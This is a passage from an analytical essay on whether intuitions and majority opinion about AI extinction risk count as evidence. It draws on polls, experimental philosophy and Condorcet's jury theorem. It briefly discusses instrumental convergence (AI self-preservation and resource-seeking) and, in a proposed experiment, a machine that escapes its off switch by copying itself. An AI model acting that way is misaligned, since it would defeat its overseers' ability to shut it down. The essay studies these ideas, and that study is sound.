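Age must account for part of the gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over (60% to 30%) and were probably more likely to use AI. But age alone could produce a 26-point gap only if nearly all the frequent users were young and nearly all the people who never used AI were old. People who never used AI may also have been less sure how to answer. Frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause in AI development. If the same was true of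 the question about extinction, some people who never used AI were undecided about the risk rather than unconcerned.

Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears seems to have found the opposite. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, the journalist David Brancaccio says that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. He could not tell from the data whether familiarity increases trust or whether technology enthusiasts are both more eager to use AI and more optimistic about it.

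The two findings may not conflict. Chapman's best-known questions on AI were about harm to politics and the economy, and someone can trust AI with their taxes while fearing what a much more powerful version might do. The mix of frequent users had probably changed as well. In April 2023 only a minority of people used AI frequently. They were early adopters, and many followed news about it closely. By 2026 far more people were using AI at work or on their phones without being especially interested in it. If interested people worry more than uninterested ones, frequent users as a group would have become calmer even if no individual had changed their mind.

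Working in technology makes little difference to the fear of extinction. In a survey of 2,177 Americans in February and March 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The question did not mention AI, and the industry group includes anyone who once sold phones or repaired printers.

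The same people were less worried than others about what technology does to attention spans (64% compared with 72%) and to physical health (52% compared with 59%), but they were somewhat more likely to think that a technology will eventually become more intelligent than people. So the industry's workers are not more relaxed about everything it makes. Perhaps they have seen for themselves that a working life in front of a screen does less damage than people suppose, but have learned nothing comparable about extinction from their jobs.

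### Learning, selection and pay

Even a large difference in opinion between engineers and everyone else would not show that the engineers had learned anything from their work, because they may have held different opinions before they started. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 computer science students think advanced AI would be dangerous, and that 10% of them take jobs building it, compared with 20% of the other 700. The industry then hires 30 worried people and 140 unworried ones. About 18% of the engineers would be worried, compared with 30% of the students, though nobody had changed their mind. If 10 of the worried engineers later resigned in protest, the figure would fall to about 13%.

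Selection into the field can also raise estimates of the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason both to expect great benefits and to fear disaster. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make it their career or to worry about its dangers.

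Safety work presumably attracts people who are already worried, so safety researchers' concern is weak evidence that the work made them worried. Departures are harder to interpret. Coxon left because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Worry can therefore lead an engineer to leave or to stay, so the people who remain could be more or less worried than those who left.

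Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. People whose jobs depend on AI seeming dangerous deserve the same suspicion, though the motive doesn't make the belief false in either case. When an engineer gives up a salary by resigning over the danger, their concern is more likely to be sincere, but that doesn't make their forecast more accurate.

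Knowing AI safety theory may matter more than experience with the technology. In Field's 2025 survey on why experts disagree, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves and gain resources to achieve it. Intelligibberish adds that the people most worried about AI are those who know the most about safety theory. But they may have read the theory because they were already worried. Some of the other 79% may also have met the idea without its name, for instance in Russell's reply to LeCun about self-preservation.

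### Studies that would separate learning from selection

The most direct way to find out is to follow the same people over time. Researchers could survey computer science students before they choose a career and then every year afterward, including those who go into other kinds of engineering and those who later leave AI. Suppose the students who become AI engineers initially put the risk of extinction at 12% on average, and at 8% five years later. If the average among students who went into other fields rose from 12% to 15% over the same period, working on AI would seem to have lowered the estimate by 7 points, rather than the 4 points suggested by the AI engineers' answers alone.

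This comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But a student who was about to become an enthusiast anyway might be more likely to join an AI company. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who narrowly won a place at a company or on a training programme with people who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been similar at the start.

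An experiment on users would be easier. Researchers could give a random half of a group free access to a capable AI system for six months and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Because chance would decide who received access, enthusiasm for technology could not explain a difference between the halves. The questions should cover extinction as well as jobs and misinformation, since using AI might reduce one fear but not another. Kestin and Soares questioned the same people before and after their event at Harvard, but they were testing the effect of an evening of argument, and experience of a technology may affect people quite differently.

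Such studies would show whether working with AI changes people's intuitions, but not whether it improves them. To test for improvement, researchers would also have to ask for forecasts they could check within a year, such as which tasks AI will be able to do and how often it will disobey instructions in safety tests. If people became more accurate on both as they gained experience, and also moved towards the same view of the extinction argument, their view would deserve extra weight. Researchers would still need to ask about each premise separately, because an engineer might become very good at predicting what AI can do and know no more than anyone else about whether people could control it.

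## Experimental philosophy: whether intuitions about AI danger are evidence at all

Experience may make engineers better at predicting today's systems, but a machine smarter than people would be unlike anything they have worked on. Some philosophers think nobody should trust intuitions about cases so far from ordinary life. They draw on experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study the intuitive judgments philosophers rely on. If they are right, the danger intuition and the tool intuition may deserve no weight as evidence.

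### The challenge to intuition

The challenge has three steps:

1. People's intuitions about a case vary with things that have no bearing on the truth, such as their culture, the order of the questions or the phrasing.
2. Judgments that vary in this way are unreliable.
3. So anyone who rests a conclusion on such intuitions needs independent evidence that they can be trusted.

If a bathroom scale's reading depended on who had stood on it last, it might sometimes be right, but you would want to check it against another scale.

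Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, argued for the first step with stories modelled on those of the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. In one, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that a thief has just taken the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob has a good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck. The question is whether he knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

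Philosophers nearly always answer that Bob only believes it, and most of the students with a Western background agreed. But more than 60% of those with family roots in the Indian subcontinent said that he knows it. Western philosophers had treated their answer as a discovery about knowledge, but it may only reflect their own upbringing.

In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that the order of questions also affects people's answers. They adapted a case known as Truetemp. In their version, a falling rock knocks Charles out and rewires his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, though he has no idea that this has happened. One day he correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room. They asked participants whether he knows it.

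Some students had first read about a chemist who learns from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas, a clear case of knowledge. Others had first read about a man who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads because he has a "special feeling", although his special feelings are right only half the time. Those who had read about the coin were more willing than those who had read about the chemist to say that Charles knows the temperature.

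The philosopher Edouard Machery developed the challenge further in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that our judgments are least reliable about the cases philosophers like best, because these cases are unusual and separate features that normally go together. In ordinary life, a person who always gets the temperature right has a thermometer, or at least some idea of how he does it. Charles is always right but has no idea how, and nobody has had practice judging people like him. Such stories also tend to contain colourful but irrelevant details, like the falling rock, that may sway readers. Machery concludes that philosophers should often suspend judgment about such cases.

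### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

The early results have not replicated well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce the Truetemp effect. Researchers later tried again with 1,626 people, compared with about 220 students in the original analysis. The table gives average agreement that Charles knows the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 5.

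| What people read first | 2008 experiment | Later replication |
|---|---|---|
| The chemist (clear knowledge) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The coin (clear lack of knowledge) | 3.2 | 3.5 |

When the same researchers asked another group for a yes or no, order did seem to matter. Only 39% of those who read Charles's story alone said that he knows, compared with 57% of those who read it after the story about the coin. With a version close to the philosopher Keith Lehrer's original, the figures were 61% and 68%, a difference that chance could explain. The one positive result out of three could also be due to chance.

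The cultural differences over Gettier cases have not held up either. In 2017 Machery and colleagues, including Stich, who had helped start the challenge in 2001, reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tend to deny knowledge in such cases.

Knobe (2021) reviews many results of this kind in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. For example, when researchers checked 14 cases on which men and women were supposed to disagree, they found a difference in only one. Knobe, himself an experimental philosopher, admits that he would have predicted large effects in every experiment he discusses and has no idea why they did not appear.

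Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call an earlier version of Knobe's account "seriously mistaken". According to Downes, in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they counted 90 studies that had found differences between groups, with more than 75,000 participants in total. Knobe replied that many of those studies compared people by individual traits instead of by culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds that even the studies that found differences between groups show a surprising amount of agreement. Part of the disagreement is about how large the differences are, since a real difference can be small. On one question about what names refer to, for instance, 56% of answers from Western participants favoured one theory, compared with 45%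 from Asian participants.

Intuitions can also be stable without being accurate. Knobe reanalysed a large study that asked people in many countries whether anyone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world, yet at least 47% of the participants must have been wrong. Opinion about AI may be similar, because people disagree within every country that pollsters have studied closely.

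### Three defences of intuition

One defence is that trained philosophers judge strange cases better than students do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by giving moral dilemmas to philosophers and non-philosophers in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the others'. In a second study, published in 2015, order still influenced philosophers who claimed expertise on that type of dilemma, even after the researchers had encouraged them to reflect.

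This shouldn't be too surprising, since a radiologist finds out from later tests whether a shadow was a tumour, but nobody ever tells a philosopher whether Charles knew the temperature. Knobe does mention one study with a result more favourable to the experts, in which personality, life experiences and skill with numbers predicted almost none of professional philosophers' views. Something else must explain most of what philosophers believe, and it could be the arguments.

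Herman Cappelen, who later helped to formulate the extinction argument, denies that philosophers depend on intuitions. In *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) he says that they give reasons for what they claim about a case, and that critics should examine those reasons instead of conducting surveys. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, had argued the opposite, that a counterexample has force only because of an intuition. Bob's case partly supports both views. A philosopher can argue that Bob doesn't know because he was merely lucky. But someone who sees nothing wrong with lucky knowledge will ask for a further argument, and eventually the philosopher will have none left to give.

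Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that there is no special faculty of intuition to distrust. We judge whether Bob knows about the car with the same abilities we use to judge whether a witness knows who robbed a bank. If a few errors discredited those abilities, we would have to doubt most ordinary judgments, including the experimenters' judgments about their own data.

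This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects all intuitions, but Machery doesn't. A driver can trust her eyes in daylight and distrust them in fog. Weinberg suggests more generally that a source of evidence deserves trust if people can detect and correct its mistakes. We can check a doubtful sight by walking closer or touching the object. Critics answer, correctly, that nobody can check perception as a whole without using perception, but the driver only needs to check what she saw in the fog.

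### Superintelligence as an unusual case

Superintelligence is a particularly good example of Machery's fog. No one has met a superintelligent machine, and the idea of one separates features that have always gone together. Every highly intelligent creature we know has a body, needs food and descends from ancestors that competed to survive. Every ordinary tool waits for someone to use it and makes no plans. A superintelligent machine might be intelligent without needing food or having such ancestors, and it might make plans even though it is a product that somebody owns.

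The danger intuition therefore applies the category of agent beyond the cases from which people learned it, and the tool intuition does the same with the category of tool. Irrelevant details can also affect these intuitions. A metal skeleton with red eyes seems more threatening than an on-screen box with the words "How can I help?", but either could be the front end of the same system.

Cappelen's defence should work better here, because both sides of the AI debate have published many arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about present facts. Most of their disputes are about predictions and causes, which evidence can help to resolve.

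The arguments also depend on comparisons with familiar things. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that will block manipulation by other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence permanently, compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Whether a listener finds either comparison apt may depend on which intuition they already have.

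Across all the topics that Koçak and colleagues studied, 76% of guests' conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise. Definitions and value judgments were the most likely to go unstated, perhaps because speakers thought them self-evident. Language models inferred the missing premises, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a speaker could easily rely on an intuition as a premise that seemed too obvious to mention.

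### Explaining away the danger intuition

The usual debunking explanations of the intuition that AI is dangerous are science fiction, a tendency to detect agency too readily, and a fear of rivals. Any of these could produce the intuition even if AI were safe.

If films caused the fear, people who watch more of them should be more afraid. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of them felt more positive about robots, though that may only be because people who like robots watch films about them.

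Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, partly avoided this problem by questioning the same Americans more than once. Watching science fiction was associated with a change in support for AI only when combined with other habits, such as following technology news. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which support was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as the *Terminator* films' Skynet, along with a message about AI getting out of control. So films may make an alarming message more persuasive. But a person can support AI research and still think superintelligence would be dangerous, and none of these researchers asked about that danger.

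In a survey of Americans about autonomous weapons, described by the political science site Good Authority, few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. This proves little, because people don't always know where their opinions came from. Still, the evidence that films produce the intuition that AI is dangerous is weak, and studios may make films about murderous machines because audiences already find the idea frightening.

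The second explanation is that evolution may have left us too ready to see minds at work, because our ancestors risked more by mistaking a lion for the wind than by mistaking the wind for a lion. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers suggested to people that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces, and people reported seeing them more than a third of the time.

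Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, thinks the same tendency helps explain why ethicists find so many moral problems in AI. He admits that he has no direct data on ethicists and points instead to cases such as ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from 1966 whose users credited it with intelligence and empathy. A survey of 266 Americans, *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, found that people who believe more strongly that AI seeks to keep functioning are more inclined to think it can have a mind of its own.

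But people can see a mind in a machine without fearing it. ELIZA's users grew fond of it, and Bracanović notes that people now treat chatbots as confidants. The experiment by Hou and colleagues also counts slightly against this explanation, because describing AI as a thinker did little to change people's views. Bracanović also assumes that AI systems are not agents in any meaningful sense. Even if he is right about present systems, people who fear superintelligence may be right to expect that someone will build an agent.

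The third explanation is that people dislike the thought of anything cleverer than themselves. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a critic who calls those who fear greater-than-human intelligence "anti-merit, anti-progress". This is an accusation, and the critic would need data to show that such dislike explains the intuition that AI is dangerous. Even if people do fear rivals, that might not discredit the intuition, because people learned to be wary of stronger rivals after being hurt by them. Similarly, someone whom strange dogs have bitten twice has a reason to fear them, although the fear may mislead them about a particular dog.

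### Explaining away the tool intuition

The corresponding explanations of the tool intuition are that people expect the future to resemble the present, that they can't imagine extinction, and that they have an interest in believing AI is safe. Researchers have tested these even less.

The first is plausible, because the software nearly everyone has used does nothing until someone opens it. Those programs would have been just as harmless whether or not a later one turned out to be lethal. But the same is true of the gorillas, whose position would be no different if superintelligence were perfectly safe, and even of past sunrises, which would have happened whether or not the sun rises tomorrow.

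Even if the tool intuition comes from familiarity with ordinary software, that doesn't by itself discredit it, because belief in tomorrow's sunrise also comes from familiarity with past cases. Past cases are good evidence about a future one when the same causes are at work in both. So this explanation undermines the tool intuition only if future AI will differ from ordinary software in ways that matter, which the two sides were already arguing about.

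Some indirect evidence suggests that imagination affects people's fears. In 2023, more Americans told YouGov they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about the end of humanity in general. Most people can picture a mushroom cloud, but few can picture the steps by which a computer program would kill everyone, and the rest may mistake this difficulty for impossibility. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* similarly suggests that people who believe machines can never match certain human abilities may be mistaking the limits of what we can now invent for the limits of what machines can do. If so, science fiction might correct a failure of imagination as well as cause false alarm.

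Financial interest may explain why some investors and executives promote the tool intuition, but it can't explain why so many other people share it. A retired bus driver with no shares in an AI company may find it just as obvious that software is only a tool. Interests can also push people toward seeing AI as dangerous, and Bracanović says the field of AI ethics rewards people for finding new problems. The bus driver could be biased too, since almost everyone would prefer to believe that humanity is safe. Psychologists could test for this bias by checking whether people find AI less dangerous after hearing that nothing can be done about the danger.

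### Whether the explanations cancel out

The two sets of explanations cancel out, leaving just the arguments, only if they are equally damaging. Suppose 60% of people would have the danger intuition if advanced AI were dangerous, and 20% would have it if AI were safe. The intuition has a likelihood ratio of 3. Then suppose films give the intuition to half of the people who would otherwise lack it, whether or not AI is dangerous. The figures become 80% and 60%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3. So a debunking explanation can remove most of a belief's value as evidence without accounting for everyone who holds it.

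Suppose also that the tool intuition was originally just as informative in the other direction, and that everyday software distorts it to the same extent. Its likelihood ratio for danger would then be 60% divided by 80%, or 3/4. If the two intuitions are independent evidence, someone who has both should multiply 4/3 by 3/4, which gives 1, and keep their prior credence. If films affected only a quarter of the people who would otherwise lack the danger intuition, its ratio would be 1.75, and someone with both intuitions who started at 30% should move to 36%.

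Nobody knows the real numbers. Researchers have studied the science fiction explanation most closely and found little support for it. The explanation from familiar software is more plausible, but it can't succeed until we know how different future AI will be from today's software. This is hardly enough to say which intuition deserves more weight.

Even if the two cancelled out exactly, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe, or that the chance of disaster is 50%. People would have to adopt whatever credence the other evidence supported. Neither side could make a Moorean shift, because neither would have a trustworthy judgment to start from.

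### The missing experiment

No researcher seems to have tested the two intuitions the way Swain and her colleagues tested intuitions about Truetemp. The closest experiments are about persuasion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested whether talk of extinction makes people neglect other harms, by randomly assigning them to read headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, or no headlines. Field's survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), randomly assigned each expert one of four passages, three of which were warnings, to see which arguments affected them.

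A third experiment is closer in method. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked people to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model has experiences of its own. AI researchers rated their support for the project from −2 to 2. Their average was 0.52 when the story didn't mention safeguards, 0.54 when the company had them and −0.60 when it lacked them. So changing one detail of an imaginary case can turn support into opposition, and in this case the detail ought to matter.

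Researchers could test intuitions about AI danger directly by describing to participants a machine that is much better than any person at planning, persuasion and engineering, then asking whether it would be dangerous and whether it could wipe out humanity by itself. They would vary some details that should affect the answers and some that should not.

| Detail | One version | Other version | Should answers change? |
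|---|---|---|---|
| Story that people read first | A pocket calculator | An invading army | No |
| Word for the machine | "Program" | "Being" | No |
| Appearance | A plain text window | A metal body with red eyes | No |
| Goals | None of its own | Goals that conflict with people's | Yes |
| Off switch | Always works | The machine can copy itself elsewhere | Yes |

If the first three details changed people's answers a lot, the challenge from experimental philosophy would apply fully to AI. Answers that ignored the last two details would be equally poor evidence, because people would be calling the machine dangerous or harmless whatever it was like. Each detail would be randomized separately, so half of the participants would see each version of it. The large Truetemp replication used 542 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect, so about 1,100 people in total would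 be enough to test all the details.

The researchers should also compare abstract questions with concrete ones. Knobe describes an experiment about a universe in which earlier events determine everything. Most people said nobody there could be fully responsible for their actions. But when another group read that a man in that universe had killed his wife and children, most said he was fully responsible. People might similarly agree that no tool could wipe out humanity by itself, then read a detailed story about a piece of software and decide that the software could.

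The researchers could test the debunking explanations by asking participants how much science fiction they watch and whether they earn money from AI. They could also give everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who do well on this test are more likely to share philosophers' intuitions about Gettier cases. If they also tended to share one of the two intuitions about AI, that intuition would be slightly more credible.

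This experiment could show that an intuition is unreliable, but an intuition could pass every part of it and still be false. Researchers would need cases with known outcomes to find the independent support the challenge requires. They could describe past inventions, some harmful and some harmless, to people who wouldn't recognise them, and ask which seemed obviously dangerous. A good score would show that people can sense danger in unfamiliar technology, but this ability might not extend to AI, because none of those inventions could outthink the people who made it.

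## Probability theory: whether majority belief is evidence that AI is dangerous

Even if one person's intuition about AI is weak evidence, the same intuition shared by millions might be strong evidence. Some people who warn about AI argue this way. When critics attacked a short argument for AI risk in an online discussion, one supporter cited polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In those polls, 86% of American voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 76% thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

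A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Discussing the poll, the political site Talking Points Memo (TPM) said this was not an issue on which to assume that "majority opinion is a good proxy for reality", but treated the point as too obvious to need an argument. Whether a majority is good evidence depends on how people arrived at their opinions, and probability theory can show how much difference that makes.

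### The argument from common consent

Philosophers and theologians used to argue in the same way that God exists because nearly everyone believes it. Kelly's *Consensus Gentium* (2011) traces this argument to Plato's *Laws* and lists Cicero, Seneca and Calvin among its supporters. Kelly considers only the modest claim that widespread belief in God is significant evidence that God exists, though other evidence might outweigh it.

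Outside philosophy, people treat each other's beliefs as evidence all the time. If Kelly thinks the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but sees his neighbours' bins on the kerb this morning, he changes his mind, because the neighbours may know something he doesn't. Even when everyone has the same evidence, other people's conclusions can reveal a mistake in his reasoning. John Stuart Mill thought a thinker should look past other people's opinions to the reasons behind them, but Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes too.

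Kelly's test is whether the best explanation of why people share a belief includes the belief being true. Suppose ten people each work out a hard sum and nine get 138. The best explanation is that 138 is correct, since nine people working separately would seldom make the same mistake. But if one person did the sum and the other eight copied, the copying explains why they agree, and their nine answers are no stronger evidence than one.

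The danger of AI might be part of the best explanation of why so many people fear it. Perhaps researchers saw signs of danger, journalists reported their warnings, and the public believed them. But the public would be just as afraid if the researchers were mistaken. Kelly also points out that a plausible rival explanation can weaken the evidence even before anyone has confirmed it. So science fiction may slightly weaken a poll on AI as evidence of danger, even though researchers have found little support for the idea that films cause the fear.

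Two defenses of the argument that widespread belief is evidence for God give little support to the same argument about AI danger. The first is that isolated peoples came to believe in gods separately, but people in most countries have heard much the same warnings about AI. The second is that most believers keep their faith through a lifetime of experience, but Americans' concern about AI ending humanity has fallen and risen again within a few years.

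### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his result in modern terms. The Condorcet jury theorem has three conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and all of them are equally likely to be right.
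- The voters are independent, meaning that if one of them is right, the others are no more and no less likely to be right.

If all three hold, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and the probability that it is right approaches 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, each with probability *p* of being right, a majority needs at least *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 correct votes. The probability that it gets them is

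P = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every h from m to n.

Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose *h* voters out of *n*. *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) works through an example with three voters who are each right two times in three. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 12/27, and all three with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, compared with 67% for one voter.

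The effect is large with thousands of voters. If the 2,064 people in Politico's poll had answered yes or no independently, each with a 52% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss. Lowering each person's chance to 48% would make the majority wrong about 97% of the time.

### What happens when voters share their mistakes

Voters are positively correlated if one of them is more likely to be right when another is. The correlation *r* is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

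effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 2,064 voters and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent voters is 2,064/104.15, or about 20. If each voter is right 52% of the time, the majority is right only about 57% of the time. The table gives results for other correlations and for voters who are right 60% of the time.

| Correlation between voters | Effective number of voters | Majority right, if each is right 52% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time |
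|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,064 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 65% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 57% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 54% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 60% |

Polling more people would hardly help. The effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1/r, which is 20 when the correlation r is 0.05. A poll of every adult in the United States would therefore be barely stronger evidence than Politico's.

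These figures are approximations, because how often the majority is right also depends on how people's mistakes are spread across questions. Suppose each person has a 56% chance of being right on nine questions out of ten, and only an 18% chance on the tenth. People are then right about 52% of the time overall, with a correlation of about 0.05, but the majority of a large group is right nine times out of ten. Nobody knows the correlation for opinions about AI and extinction, or can measure it from one question whose answer is still unknown.

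### Whether the question has two answers

Most polls on extinction offer several levels of risk, so whether a majority sees danger depends on which levels count as dangerous. A campaigner could cite Politico's 63% to say that most Americans think AI is dangerous, and an opponent could reply that only 37% rated the risk above moderate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Michael Morreau about the median of graded answers, which is the middle answer when they are put in order. In Politico's poll the median was "moderate". The median of a large independent group is almost certain to be correct if each person's bias is smaller than their chance of choosing the correct grade. Bias is the difference between the chance of rating too high and the chance of rating too low. But if the real risk is almost nil, people can only err by rating it too high, and if disaster is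 almost certain, only by rating it too low. Their bias may then be too large for the theorem to apply, and many people in the AI debate think the truth is close to one of these extremes.

For majority belief to be evidence, the question must also have a correct answer, as the question of whether AI will destroy humanity does. The question of whether a 5% chance counts as "moderate" has no correct answer unless the pollster defines the word.

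Majority opinions can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose Ana accepts both premises of the extinction argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that such AI would destroy humanity. Ben accepts only the first, and Cleo accepts only the second. Two out of three accept each premise, but only Ana's views support the conclusion. Whether to trust the majority on the premises or on the conclusion depends on which one people are better at judging.

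In Yahoo's October 2025 poll, a majority thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and a larger majority expected AI never to surpass human intelligence. Anyone who cites the first result as evidence should explain why the second doesn't count as evidence too.

### Whether people are more likely to be right than wrong

Estlund thinks the main obstacle to using Condorcet's theorem in politics is that we can't easily know whether voters are right more than half the time. The obstacle is at least as great for AI, because nobody has yet seen whether people's judgments about superintelligent machines are right.

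How often people are right depends on which questions we count, so even if they are right about most things, it doesn't follow that they are probably right that AI is dangerous. Jurors may reach the correct verdict in most trials but the wrong one in most trials where a convincing witness lies. Likewise, people may be good at recognising danger from dogs and cliffs but bad at recognising it in machines that do not exist yet.

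A large poll can show how far people's accuracy is from chance, but not whether it is above or below chance. If people answered a yes-or-no question independently and all had the same chance of being right, a 63% to 37% split would mean that this chance was either about 63%, in which case the majority would almost certainly be right, or about 37%, in which case it would almost certainly be wrong. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would learn nothing from the poll about which side was correct, however many people answered.

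People with nonattitudes make a majority less informative but not misleading. If they guess, they are right half the time, which moves the group's average accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Average accuracy falls below 50% only if something leads people towards the wrong answer, such as frightening films if AI is safe or years of harmless software if it is dangerous.

How often people are right may also depend on what the truth is. A panel of climate scientists can more easily recognise that the world will warm than that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if both are true. Extinction caused by AI is one specific outcome among many possible futures, so sensible people might not expect it even if it was coming. In The Argument's poll, only 27% of voters thought extinction likely. This is less reassuring than it seems, because most people might have given the same answer even if AI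 was going to destroy humanity.

Even a crowd that reasons perfectly can be wrong if its evidence is incomplete. Mathematicians voting on whether a conjecture is true could in principle settle the matter by finding a proof. But nobody can yet examine the AI systems that the extinction argument is about, so today's evidence may not show whether they would destroy humanity.

### Whether people judge independently

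Politico's respondents answered privately, so they did not copy one another. But they could still have made the same mistake for the same reason, as jurors do when one lying witness fools them all. Many respondents had seen the same films and read the same news, including the warnings from Anthropic's current and former employees. If those warnings were mistaken, they probably misled many people.

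We could try to restore independence by taking shared influences into account. Among people who have all read the same warning, one person's opinion may give no further clue to another's. But each person's chance of being right then depends on whether the warning was right, which is what we hoped to learn from the poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between Condorcet's conditions. We can't assume that people are more often right than wrong if we account for everything they share, or that they are independent if we don't.

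### Why a fallible crowd may still be worth consulting

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, replace Condorcet's theorem with a more cautious one, in which large crowds are fallible but more reliable than small groups. They allow that shared circumstances sometimes mislead everyone, and assume only that circumstances help people by any given amount at least as often as they mislead them by that amount.

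For example, suppose the news gives each person a 60% chance of being right on six questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the other four. One person is then right 52% of the time, and a majority vote among three people is right about 53% of the time. With thousands of people, the majority is right about 60% of the time, because it is nearly always right on the six questions where the news helps and nearly always wrong on the four where it misleads. Asking more people could not raise the figure above 60%, but better news could.

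The Condorcet jury theorem is a reason to give some weight to a majority that fears AI, provided that news about AI informs people more often than it misleads them. It does not show that the public is a better judge than researchers, because the theorem compares groups whose members are all equally likely to be right. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time, and they judge independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

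However, a large enough crowd can overcome that disadvantage. A majority of about 40 independent people who are each right 60% of the time would match the expert. Kelly gives the example of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where polling the studio audience was a better choice than telephoning the friend the contestant thought most likely to know the answer. But the audience members had not discussed the question, whereas the public has been hearing about AI for years.

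### Following people who know more

Shared sources do not always make a crowd less reliable. Estlund imagines an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time, somewhat more often than they would by chance, and each is right 60% of the time. Estlund shows that the two voters can still be independent, so that when one is right, the other is still right 60% of the time. In his comparison case, the voters agree with the leader only as often as they would by chance, and each is right 55% of the time. In a crowd of 101 independent voters, raising each voter's reliability from 55% to 60% would raise the majority's reliability from about 84% to 98%.

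For this to work, voters must be good at choosing when to follow. Suppose a leader is right 70% of the time, and a voter agrees with the leader on seven questions out of ten, picked at random. The voter is right when they agree and the leader is right, or when they disagree and the leader is wrong, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Estlund calculates that two such voters could be independent of each other only if each was right at least 70% of the time. To do that well, they would have to recognise many of the leader's mistakes. His example is a newspaper reader who knows the editorial writers' blind spots and the commercial pressures on them. Someone reading about AI might similarly believe a company's staff about what a system did in a test, but be more sceptical of their forecasts. If everyone always followed the leader, a crowd of any size would be right exactly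 as often as the leader.

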